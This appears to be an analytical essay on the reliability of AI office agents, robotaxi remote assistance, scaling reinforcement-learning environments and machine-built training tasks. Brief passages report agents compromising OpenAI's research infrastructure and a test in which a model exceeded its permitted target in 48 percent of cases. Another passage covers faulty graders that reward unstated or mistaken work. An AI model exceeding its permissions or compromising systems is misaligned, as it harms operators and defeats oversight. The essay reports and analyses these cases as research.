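An office agent can save time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time and the person does the task themselves whenever it fails, the task takes an average of 20 + 0.54 × 180 minutes, or just under two hours. The agent would save time at any success rate above 11 percent. This depends on a quick and accurate check. If the person needs two hours to tell good work from bad, using an agent with a 46 percent success rate takes longer on average than doing the task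 alone.

Driving and office work differ in several ways that affect how much reliability they need. Office work also varies widely, so the table separates drafts from actions with lasting effects.

| | Driving | Drafting a report or spreadsheet | Sending a payment or giving a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Possible injury or death | Usually some extra work | Possible large loss or injury |
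| Time to react | Often under a second | Usually hours or days | Plenty beforehand, sometimes none afterwards |
| Undoing it | Impossible after a collision | Restore an earlier version | Often impossible |
| Review beforehand | Impossible for most manoeuvres | Usually easy | Usually possible |
| Human fallback | Remote staff, if the car can wait | A colleague | A colleague, if the agent asks first |

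Reviewing an agent's work is worthwhile when the review costs less than the error rate times the share of errors the reviewer catches times the cost of an error. Suppose an agent gets 2 percent of pivot tables wrong, each mistake costs $200, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of them. Reviewing a table saves $3.20 on average, which is less than the $5 cost of five minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. If the mistake is instead a $20,000 payment that the company can't recover, a check with the same error and catch rates saves $320 on average. The company should keep checking payments until the agent gets fewer than about 1 in 3,200 wrong.

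### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxis operate without a human driver on board but still rely on people. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time. They supported 3,000 cars, or about 43 each, though not all the cars were driving at once.

Those 70 people provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was then giving over 400,000 rides a week, so they had at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average, including time spent waiting for requests. This rules out people secretly driving the cars, but it doesn't show that requests are rare, since the average ride could still include about five requests of 20 seconds each.

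Nobody outside the self-driving companies knows how often their remote staff step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose this. Karpathy suspected in 2025 that self-driving companies had moved the person out of sight instead of removing them, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. The staffing figures partly support him, since people are still involved, but far fewer than one per car.

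Waymo's cars request information from remote staff, and the software can accept or reject the answer. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the staff are abroad. A person also needs time to understand the scene, so the car has to handle emergencies itself. Several companies design their cars to stop safely, typically at the side of the road, if the cars lose contact with remote staff.

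Some companies let remote staff do more than advise the car. Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 miles an hour, though Waymo says they have never done so outside training. Remote staff can also be wrong. American accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from them.

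An office agent can usually wait more safely than a car. If it isn't sure about an invoice, it can leave the invoice unpaid until a colleague answers. But the colleague may need much longer to help than a self-driving car's remote staff, who can often understand a blocked junction from a few camera images. Someone who joins a six-hour analysis halfway through may have to read most of the earlier work before they can help.

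### Work that nobody can undo

Human approval makes agents much safer in payments and medicine because a person can catch a mistake before it causes harm. A clerk can hold a transfer to an unfamiliar account, and a physician who read MYCIN's advice on cholera could have added the missing fluids. The danger grows when a company removes the approval step to save time, or when the agent is right so often that reviewers stop reading carefully.

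Security is harder because an agent can do harm while it works, before it has produced anything to approve. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Preventing this required restricting what the agents could reach, as well as checking their finished work.

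OpenAI later tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when tested without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But even 300 cases without a failure couldn't rule out a failure rate just under 1 percent. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 such situations a day would exceed its permissions almost ten times a day.

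## Does training on more environments help in environments never seen?

An office agent will encounter software and company rules that no lab has reproduced in training, so its reliability depends partly on how well its training carries over to them. In experiments with small models, training on more environments improves results in new ones, mostly when the new ones resemble the training environments. The benefit is usually small when the environments differ, and training in one can then make a model worse at another.

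### Three kinds of scaling

People use the term "environment scaling" for several different things. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment by its rules: which actions are available, how the world changes in response, what the model observes and what feedback it gets. Suppose a lab trains a model on pivot-table tasks in a spreadsheet clone. Collecting more attempts at those tasks is trajectory scaling. Writing new tasks for the same clone, such as drawing charts, is task scaling. Environment scaling means building software that works differently, with other commands, file formats or error messages. Zhang and colleagues argue that only environment scaling prepares a model for a change in the rules.

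*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. In the standard test, which *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes, researchers train a separate agent for each game on 200 levels, or 500 in hard mode, then test it on the full range of levels. In all 16 games, leading algorithms did significantly worse on the full range than on their training levels. The rules of each game stayed the same, so these agents had trouble even with new tasks in a familiar environment.

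Language models are trained on a large amount of text before they practise in any environment, which makes new tasks in the same environment much easier for them. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on only the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its score on the harder tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 percent. Success on new tasks in the same shop is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do in different software. Measuring that requires a held-out environment, which the developers keep out of training and use only for testing.

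### From one environment to 256

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether the number of environments matters. They wrote 400 small environments, each a program that generates one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a sudoku, and checks the answers. Each environment starts with easy problems and adds a harder level whenever the model gets at least 90 percent right at the current top level.

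They set aside 50 environments for testing, with 50 problems from each. They trained models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others, each containing the smaller ones. The smallest collection contained only multiplication. The second added division, sorting and a game, and the third added problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. The four models had 1.5 or 7 billion weights, and two had already been through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. A model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the software discarded the problem if all 16 got the same score.

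All four models did better on the held-out environments with each larger collection. Even the multiplication environment can generate unlimited problems, so the smaller collections lacked variety but had plenty of practice material. Zeng and colleagues plot the gains but don't list the numbers, and the collections grow in uneven steps (4-fold, 4-fold and 16-fold). The experiment is therefore good evidence that more environments help, but not of how much each one adds.

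The held-out environments were also fairly similar to the training ones. Judging by their names, many were close variants of environments in the largest training collection. For example, CountdownClose and DoubleStackSorting were held out, while CountdownEqual and SingleStackSorting were used in training. In every environment the model reads a question and writes one answer, whereas in a spreadsheet clone it has to take many actions and respond to their results.

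A second experiment tested transfer to tasks less like the training environments. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-weight model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training on about 136,000 problems. (A GPU is the type of chip that does the training.) Another 1,100 GPU hours on all 400 environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points, while 3,600 more hours on the old problems raised it by only 0.49 points. The environments imitated none of these tests, so some skill carried over. However, any new material might have helped a model that had little left to learn from its old problems, and the environments' adjustable difficulty probably contributed too.

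### Larger collections of software tools

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of environment counts in *Agent-World*, training models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. Each environment consists of a database and tools for reading or changing it. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4 percent with no environments to 38.5 percent with all 1,978. It rose rapidly up to 500 environments and more slowly after that.

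Half of the total gain came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7 to 47 percent. The starting scores match those of the untrained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Dong and colleagues' models had learned to imitate 40,000 attempts by a stronger model before reinforcement learning, so part of the improvement may come from imitation. The number of tasks may also have grown with the number of environments, in which case the results would not separate the effects of the two.

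Results on individual products suggest the skills carried over unevenly. A 14-billion-weight version improved from 9.5 to 38.1 percent on tasks using Postgres, a database program. It stayed at 4.4 percent on GitHub tasks and went from 0 to 3.6 percent on Notion, a note-taking application. The largest of these gains came on the tasks most like the training environments, which were all built around databases.

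In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training on 50, 75 and 85 environments, using models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. Scores on a test of multi-turn tool use rose with each increase, but less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. Xu and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, but their range is too narrow to show that, because the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. If every environment helped equally, the second gain would be 40 percent of the first. If the score instead rose by a fixed amount with each doubling, a common form of diminishing returns, the second gain would be ln(85/75)/ln(75/50), or about 31 percent of the first. If the first gain were 5 points, the second would be 2.0 points with equal returns and 1.5 with diminishing returns, a difference that chance variation between training runs could easily hide.

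Xu and colleagues also tested models that other teams had trained on larger collections, including one from *EnvScaler* (2026) and one from a project called AWM. All the models in the table started from Qwen3-8B, and each score is an average over four sets of tests.

| Training collection | Environments | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.4 |
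| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.7 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 28.7 |

The model trained on the most environments did slightly worse than the untrained one. The table shows that the number of environments is a poor measure of a collection's value. It doesn't show that extra environments do harm, because the teams used different training methods and Xu and colleagues had an interest in a good result for their own collection. Even the EnvFactory model did worse on some tasks. Its score on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company fell from 21.9 to 13.2 percent.

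Choosing environments to suit the model may matter more than adding more of them. *EnvHarness* (2026) compared equal numbers of coding environments from three sources, extracting written lessons from each set that a model could look up while it worked. Lessons from environments aimed at the model's current weaknesses helped more than lessons from unmodified or automatically generated ones. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the study did not test whether reinforcement learning would benefit in the same way.

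### Transfer between unlike environments

Xi and colleagues trained models in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. Besides WebShop, they used SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a text version of Minecraft), AlfWorld (household chores described in text) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid of rooms). The table shows the change in the 7-billion-weight model's score, in percentage points. Each row is a separate training run.

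| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| AlfWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The average gain was 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in other environments. A smaller model, with 3 billion weights, gave similar results.

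The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, plausibly because the model had learned to search for key details and had become better at picking useful information out of long pages. Before training, it typed a shopper's entire request into WebShop's search bar. The worst result was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 percent. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list.

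A lab can still get a broadly capable model by training in many environments, even if each one helps little in the others. Expert systems also gain coverage piece by piece. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it did slightly better in TextCraft than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score dropped by only 0.2 points. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. But skills can interfere with each other. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft cut the model's WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0 percent.

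In preliminary experiments at Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*) found, more worryingly, that as training went on, models improved in the environment they practised in but got worse in the others. They then used an 8-billion-weight model and four environments to look for features of an environment that limit this decline. Realism was not the main feature. Practice in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle on a grid, carried over better to a simulated science laboratory than practice in AlfWorld did, although AlfWorld looks much more like a laboratory.

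How well training carried over to other environments seemed to depend on how much information the model had to process at each step and how much planning the tasks required. Comparing four environments isn't enough to establish such a link, so Liu and colleagues also added small amounts of irrelevant text to what the model saw during training. This consistently improved its results in other environments, presumably because the model had to learn to pick out the relevant information. Adding unrelated messages to the inbox could be an easy way to improve an office environment.

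Sources disagree about how well training on mathematics transfers to other abilities. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports strong transfer from mathematics, code and science, though it also mentions cases where training severely damaged other skills. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. How far mathematics transfers therefore depends on the model as well as the tasks, which could explain why the earlier reports differ.

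Variety in training environments may also help a model in environments it has never seen. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four environments. The model trained on the artificial problems did better on mathematics tests, despite having less data. But the two sets differed in more than the number of environments, so the result is only suggestive.

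### Was the skill already there?

Reinforcement learning can raise a score either by teaching a model something new or by making it use what it already knows more often. The survey favours the second explanation for mathematics, code and science. It attributes the strong transfer in these fields to how much pretraining text covers them. If so, reinforcement learning may work less well for office procedures that few people have written about.

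Liu and colleagues' model at first succeeded at almost none of the simulated laboratory's tasks, and extensive reinforcement learning there didn't change that. They had to show it expert demonstrations first, because GRPO needs some successes to learn from.

Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies a Qwen model used before and after mathematics training, on 240 questions with 16 attempts each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so training had mostly narrowed the model's choices. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the untrained model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

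They also propose a simplified mathematical model in which an AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With two strategies and one practised task, their formula for the effect on a new task reduces to

*O*₁ = *O*₀ × *R*ᶜ,

where *O*₀ and *O*₁ are the odds of picking the first strategy in the new task before and after training, *R* is the factor by which training raised those odds in the practised task, and *c* measures how similar the two tasks are in the AI's internal representation.

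Suppose a model checks its totals against the raw data in 20 percent of attempts, or odds of 1 to 4, both in a spreadsheet clone and in an unfamiliar accounting program. Training in the clone raises the rate there to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, so *R* is 16. If *c* is 0.5, the odds in the accounting program rise by a factor of 16^0.5, or 4, and the model checks its totals there half the time. If *c* is 0, the rate in the accounting program stays at 20 percent.

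The same formula explains how training can do harm. If training rewards choosing from a list of actions, the model becomes more likely to try the same strategy on a similar-looking task that has no list, where it can't work. Training on more environments should help by rewarding strategies that work in many environments over those that work in only one. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave the related advice that tasks should be similar to each other and draw on common skills.

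All the models in these experiments are small, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. *EnvScaler* reports that its smaller models were more easily misled by unreliable scores and learned strategies that worked poorly in unseen environments. Larger models didn't consistently gain more in *EnvFactory*, where the average score rose by 3.5 points for the smallest model, 6.7 for the middle one and 4.2 for the largest. Leading models are far more capable, and GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar puzzle games suggests that they generalize much further, but the labs say little about the tasks these models were trained on.

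Forethought says in passing, without citing a study, that generalization from reinforcement learning is fairly limited. This fits the experiments with one training environment well. The experiments with hundreds of environments are more encouraging, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from having trained on a similar environment.

### Measuring a generalization radius

Training on a larger collection of environments can raise scores in held-out environments for two reasons. The collection is more likely to include something similar to each held-out environment, or the model may have become able to apply its skills in environments less like those it trained on. One could use the term "generalization radius" for how different a new environment can be before the model's skills stop transferring. If that radius stays fixed, a lab has to keep adding environments to cover the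 long tail of rare cases, one group of similar cases at a time.

Measuring the radius requires a measure of transfer and a measure of distance. For transfer, one can compare the benefit of training elsewhere with the benefit of training in the held-out environment itself:

transfer ratio = (*E* − *B*) / (*D* − *B*),

where *B* is the untrained model's success rate in the held-out environment, *E* is its rate after training elsewhere and *D* is its rate after training there directly. In Xi and colleagues' results, going from SearchQA to WebShop gives 18.5/57.9, or 32 percent. Only 3 of the 20 pairs of different environments in the table reach 50 percent. In all three the model was tested in BabyAI, where it already succeeded 67 percent of the time before training.

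Distance between environments is harder to define. Zhang and colleagues suggest running the same AI agents in two environments and measuring how much the resulting sequences of observations, actions and feedback differ. Two programs that behave identically would then be at distance zero, even if their code differs. But almost any two applications display different text, so a simple version of this measure would put nearly all of them at the maximum distance, even though Liu and colleagues found that similar wording was not a main factor in transfer.

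A cruder measure is the number of an environment's four parts that differ substantially from those of the nearest training environment. A builder can change the parts of a spreadsheet clone one at a time, by replacing its commands, changing how it calculates dates, showing the model a screenshot instead of a structured description, and removing its error messages. The generalization radius is the largest number of changed parts at which the average transfer ratio is still at least 50 percent. The threshold is arbitrary, but any fixed value would allow comparisons.

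To test whether the radius grows, a lab could start with 10 clones and make four altered versions of each, with one, two, three and four parts changed. These 40 versions would be held out of training. Every training run would include the 10 original clones, with 100 tasks each, so each held-out version would stay the same distance from its nearest training environment. The other 9,000 tasks would come from 10, 100 or 1,000 further environments, depending on the run, all of which differ from the clones in all four parts. Every run would use 10,000 tasks and the same amount of computing.

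The transfer ratios below are invented to show two possible outcomes.

| Parts changed | 10 further environments | 1,000, if the radius is fixed | 1,000, if the radius grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 20% |

The radius is 2 in the first two columns of results and 3 in the last. Before training, the lab should also let the model attempt each held-out task many times, perhaps 1,000. The tasks it never solves would show whether training had given it a new skill. Improvement on the others might show only that the model used an existing skill more often.

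The experiment would need nine runs, three at each collection size, with a different choice of further environments each time. Training directly in each held-out environment, to find *D*, would take another 40. Zeng and colleagues' runs took between 350 and 1,500 GPU hours each. At that rate, all 49 runs would take at most about 74,000 hours and cost roughly $220,000, assuming $3 an hour. The computing could cost more than that, because office tasks take longer than puzzles. Building the 1,000 further environments would cost much more than the computing unless the lab already owned them. A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on environments could afford the experiment on a small model. It should then repeat the experiment on larger models, because the radius might grow with the number of environments only once a model is big enough.

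## Can AI systems build the environments themselves?

AI systems can already build simple practice tasks, including the software, data and grader each one needs, for less than a dollar apiece. But many of these tasks are faulty, and the AI systems building them work mostly from public information. The builders of expert systems ran into similar limits when they tried to automate knowledge gathering.

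### Two attempts from the expert-systems era

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes a session with TEIRESIAS, the program that let specialists correct MYCIN's rules themselves. MYCIN has wrongly listed Pseudomonas as a likely cause of an infection. TEIRESIAS shows the physician the rule responsible, which applied only because MYCIN had not identified the organism's family. The physician says it should have been Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS displays the rules that could have led to that conclusion, and the physician decides that one is missing and types it in. The program then compares the new rule with similar ones, which usually include a condition about how the organism entered the body, and suggests adding one. Finally, it reruns the case.

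The method replaced a general request for knowledge about blood infections with a request for one particular rule, which is easier for a specialist to answer. But Davis had created the error by deleting a rule from a working system. He thought the method was better suited to the later stages of a project, when a few rules are missing, than to the early stages, when whole areas are missing. The physician also had to know the missing rule and be able to state it. TEIRESIAS could list the topics on which MYCIN had few rules, but it couldn't determine how many a topic needed, which might be three or four or more than a hundred.

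Donald Michie and Ross Quinlan worked on learning rules from examples instead. Michie posed the problem of using only the features of a chess position to decide whether the side with a knight would lose to the side with a rook within a fixed number of moves. In response, Quinlan developed ID3, a program that builds a decision tree, which is a series of questions leading to a classification.

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, shows how it works on 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for some activity and five not. ID3 measures the uncertainty in a group as

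−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of suitable mornings. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the mornings are alike. For nine out of 14 it is 0.940. Dividing the mornings into sunny, overcast and rainy ones lowers the average to 0.694, a bigger drop than dividing them by temperature, humidity or wind, so ID3 asks about the sky first. It then repeats the calculation within each group. Asking about humidity on sunny days and wind on rainy ones classifies all 14 correctly.

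ID3 found correct decision trees for sets of up to 30,000 examples, whereas interviews with experts typically produced a few rules per person per day. Westinghouse credited a commercial descendant of the program with raising revenue by more than $10 million a year. But people still had to choose which features to record and supply cases with known answers, and existing records could lack uncommon cases. Experts also recognised little of their field in the trees, which Quinlan called the "chief obstacle" to building large expert systems this way. Alen Shapiro made the results readable by splitting a problem into smaller ones and learning a tree for each. In one case, nine small trees that made sense to an expert replaced a large one that didn't. But an expert had to help split the problem, which brought back some of the interviewing that ID3 was supposed to avoid.

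### How a current pipeline works

Opaque results are less of an obstacle today because labs accept that nobody can read a model's weights. Building the environments is the expensive part, and language models can now do much of it. Xu and colleagues' EnvFactory divides this work among several AI agents, and its 85 environments compared well with larger collections.

A search agent looks for gaps in the existing collection and reads online documentation for software that would fill them. If it chooses hotel booking, for example, it describes the tools the environment should have, such as one that lists hotels and one that books a room. A coding agent then designs a database and writes a program for each tool. The programs must use a date stored with the other data instead of reading the computer's clock, so that every attempt starts on the same day.

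A testing agent then checks that the tools match their descriptions, run without crashing, return the expected results and change the database correctly. If a test fails, the testing agent reports the likely cause and the coding agent tries again. Building one environment takes about three minutes and 223,000 tokens, and 92.9 percent of attempts succeed.

To derive tasks, the pipeline maps which tools depend on others. For example, booking a room requires a hotel's ID number, which a user wouldn't know, so the tool that lists hotels has to come first. The pipeline picks a workable sequence of tools, fills the database to suit it and writes a user's request. It then makes the request less explicit, such as by replacing an ID with "the hotel we discussed". An agent attempts the task several times, and the pipeline keeps the best attempt as the reference solution.

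The grader combines two comparisons with that reference:

score = *α* × (match in tool calls) + (1 − *α*) × (match in final database) − length penalty.

Two good solutions can use different steps, and the final database doesn't show whether the model looked up what it needed. Weighting the steps and the final database equally (*α* = 0.5) worked better than using either alone.

The remaining step is to filter the tasks by difficulty. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each task eight times. For reinforcement learning, they kept the tasks the model solved between one and six times, along with 220 it never solved, in case they became learnable.

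### Counts, costs and rejects

Other pipelines start from different material. *Agent World Model* (2026), the AWM project in Xu and colleagues' comparison, began with 100 scenario names. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) uses records of how existing applications are used to build imitations of them. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks from a description in ordinary language. Some of these projects count every task as a separate environment, so the table lists tasks and environments separately where possible.

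| Pipeline | Output | Building cost | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 85 environments, 2,575 tasks | 223,000 tokens per environment | 92.9% of environments succeeded |
| *EnvScaler* | 191 environments | – | 28.2% of 266 rejected |
| *Agent World Model* | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks | – | over 85% worked at the first attempt |
| *GUI-GENESIS* | 1,118 tasks | $302, or 27 cents per task | 82.65% passed |
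| Li and colleagues | 1,040 tasks using 15 services | $80, or 8 cents per task | failures retried up to three times |
| Jiang and colleagues | 5,465 tasks using 223 applications | – | 71.6% solvable, 88.3% after repairs |

Machine-built tasks look much cheaper than the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees reported paying for most tasks, but they are mostly simpler, and the checks differ in strictness. *EnvScaler* kept any environment that passed more than 85 percent of its tests, so an environment it kept could still fail one test in ten. *GUI-GENESIS* kept the last version of tasks that never passed, to match the set of tasks used in the real applications.

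Real scientific software is harder to set up. *EnvAgent* (2026) got 36 to 49 of 54 research repositories running, depending on the underlying model, while the comparison systems got 20 to 28 running.

### Faults that a working solution doesn't reveal

Most pipelines require the grader to accept a reference solution. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), for example, admits an environment only if its reference solution earns full marks. Jiang and colleagues also require that the grader reject the starting state and that each check for a required change fail when some step of the solution is left out.

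Of the 4,662 tasks that passed these tests in the main round, a capable model failed 1,324 in all eight attempts. An AI agent diagnosed the causes. In 52 percent of these failed tasks, the grader required something that neither the request nor the company rules mentioned. In another 23 percent, a record or tool was missing or inconsistent. Only the remaining 25 percent were sound tasks that were too hard for the model. The faulty graders had passed the tests because the same model wrote both the grader and the reference solution, so the solution already met the unstated requirement.

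Lenient graders are harder to find this way, because a task that a model appears to solve is never diagnosed. For example, the model building a task may fail to subtract refunds from revenue in both the reference solution and the grader. The task then passes every automatic test, and a learning model that makes the same mistake gets full marks. Using a different model to build the tasks helps only if it makes different mistakes.

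The model that builds an environment can be weaker than the one trained in it. In Jiang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, a model that scored 32.3 percent on a test of business workflows wrote graders for one that scored 37.6 percent. The stronger model's score rose to about 40 percent. All seven versions saved during training beat the starting score, but most of the margins were small enough to be due to chance. Scores also levelled off early, while training rewards kept rising.

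Another solution is to build the environments without language models. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes fictional worlds generated entirely by rules, so a program can determine every answer exactly, and generating each extra world takes almost no resources. These worlds can train capable search agents, but they lack the varied language of human-written text.

### Comparisons with human work

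Li and colleagues compared 104 of their machine-built tasks with 104 written by people. The machine-built tasks scored higher for clarity (3.52 against 3.38) and for how well the instructions, tools and grading fitted together (0.59 against 0.51). But a language model gave the scores, and it couldn't inspect the human-written graders directly. The paper's claim that automation is 13,800 times cheaper implies that a human-written task costs about $1,060. That is within the market range, but it comes to over $500 an hour at the paper's estimate of two hours per task.

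Human experts rate machine-built environments lower than model judges do. In *RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns research papers into environments for AI research, experts gave 90 environments an average of 4.24 out of 5, and three model judges gave them 4.54. The largest gap was on whether a single idea could exhaust a task, which the experts scored 3.09 on average and the model judges 3.98. Even the model judges rated a set of manually built tasks higher on this criterion, although they rated the machine-built ones higher for resisting shortcuts.

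People can also make environments too convenient. *WorkWorlds* (2026) gave agents the same eight tasks in a simulated company built before anyone had chosen the tasks, and again with materials that experts had selected for those tasks. The pass rate rose from 68.0 percent in the company to 76.7 percent with the selected materials, because agents found the evidence more often. A pipeline that fills a database to suit each task may have the same problem unless it adds plenty of irrelevant records.

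The best evidence on machine-written content comes from Jiang and colleagues, who replaced one ingredient of their pipeline at a time. The pipeline normally combines code from real open-source applications, public datasets, and steps from published business procedures. They trained the same model on 885 successful attempts from each version. With real material, it scored 30.3 percent on the business test, compared with 28.0 percent when a model had invented the data and 27.3 percent when a model had invented the steps. The differences are small, and each version had only one training run, but real material also did best on two other tests.

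### Thousands of similar tasks

The steps the model invented were less varied, with more generic database operations and fewer replies to helpdesk requests, which are common in real offices. Of 3,471 steps, the number that created a record rose from 51 to 371, and the number that deleted or archived a row rose from 11 to 332. Replies to helpdesk requests fell from 302 to 34.

A gap in the pipeline's design can also affect every task it produces. All of Jiang and colleagues' requests called for at least one change to the data, so the model never earned a reward for declining. After training on successful attempts, two models became five to eight percentage points worse at recognising when they shouldn't use a tool.

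Combining existing parts increases the number of tasks much faster than their variety. *CrossEnv* (2026) generates 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments, and building those environments took about 4,000 tokens per candidate. The combined tasks are useful practice for work that spans several programs, but every business rule in them already exists in at least one of the 100 environments. Zhang and colleagues, who favour building many environments, acknowledge the concern that models may learn the quirks of a synthetic collection instead of skills they can use elsewhere.

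### The cost of checking

At 27 cents each, 10,000 tasks cost $2,700. Checking them all would cost $2 million if an engineer paid $100 an hour spent two hours on each, about as long as the reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro needed. A lab could instead check a random sample. *POSEIDON* (2026), which builds environments from scientific code, sets out an audit of 600 tasks in which the reviewers can't see the automatic checker's verdicts. With the same pay and time per task, that audit would cost $120,000. If 10 percent of the sample were faulty, the lab would know the percentage of faulty tasks in the full set to within about 2.4 percentage points, but not which of the 9,400 unchecked tasks to remove.

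Checking takes much less work when faults share causes. Jiang and colleagues traced 997 repairs to 33 causes. Most of these were ambiguous types of check or poor instructions to the building agent. One correction could therefore fix many tasks, including future ones. This is an advantage over XCON, whose engineers often had to change rules one at a time. But somebody has to notice a fault first, so people's time is best used on tasks that models appear to solve.

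### Beyond the best human examples

Forethought expects training data to become harder to improve once its quality exceeds what the best human experts can provide. Until then, companies can draw on existing knowledge. They can pay a banker to build a financial model, or have an AI recreate a complex program whose behaviour shows what a correct copy must do. Beyond that level, an AI has to design tasks that teach it to make software better than any that exists.

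Forethought thinks this would slow AI progress without stopping it, because people can often set and check problems they couldn't solve. Its argument concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement helps them make the next one faster. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If poorer data makes each take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process.

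The conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same. If the first step took 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each step would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. That could happen if more advanced work were harder to check, so the argument is stronger for fields such as mathematics, where a program can verify the result.

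According to Forethought, new research methods are a second source of delay. Today's models learned about current AI techniques from millions of human-written explanations and programs. An AI that invents a new technique has to write the explanations and programs for it, and models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than models trained on data that includes some human work.

### Knowledge inside firms

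A pipeline can use a spreadsheet program's manual, but not an unwritten agreement that one customer may always pay late. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI companies would have about 300 years of experience per job. It acknowledges that many firms would refuse to share these recordings, since their data may give them an edge over competitors. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

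Forethought expects most firms in competitive industries to share their data with AI companies eventually. An AI company could pay more for the data than the firm would ever earn from it, or train a model that only that firm may use. An exclusive model protects the firm's advantage but prevents the AI company from pooling what it learns. Managers may also distrust the AI company, and employees have good reason to resist training their replacements.

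Forethought's forecast that AI would then learn most work in these industries within a year assumes that AI can learn from as few examples as a person, but today's models need far more. Until that changes, automation only moves the bottleneck. Labs can give models almost unlimited practice with software whose workings are public, but they still need people to find the faults that automatic tests miss and firms willing to show how their work is really done.
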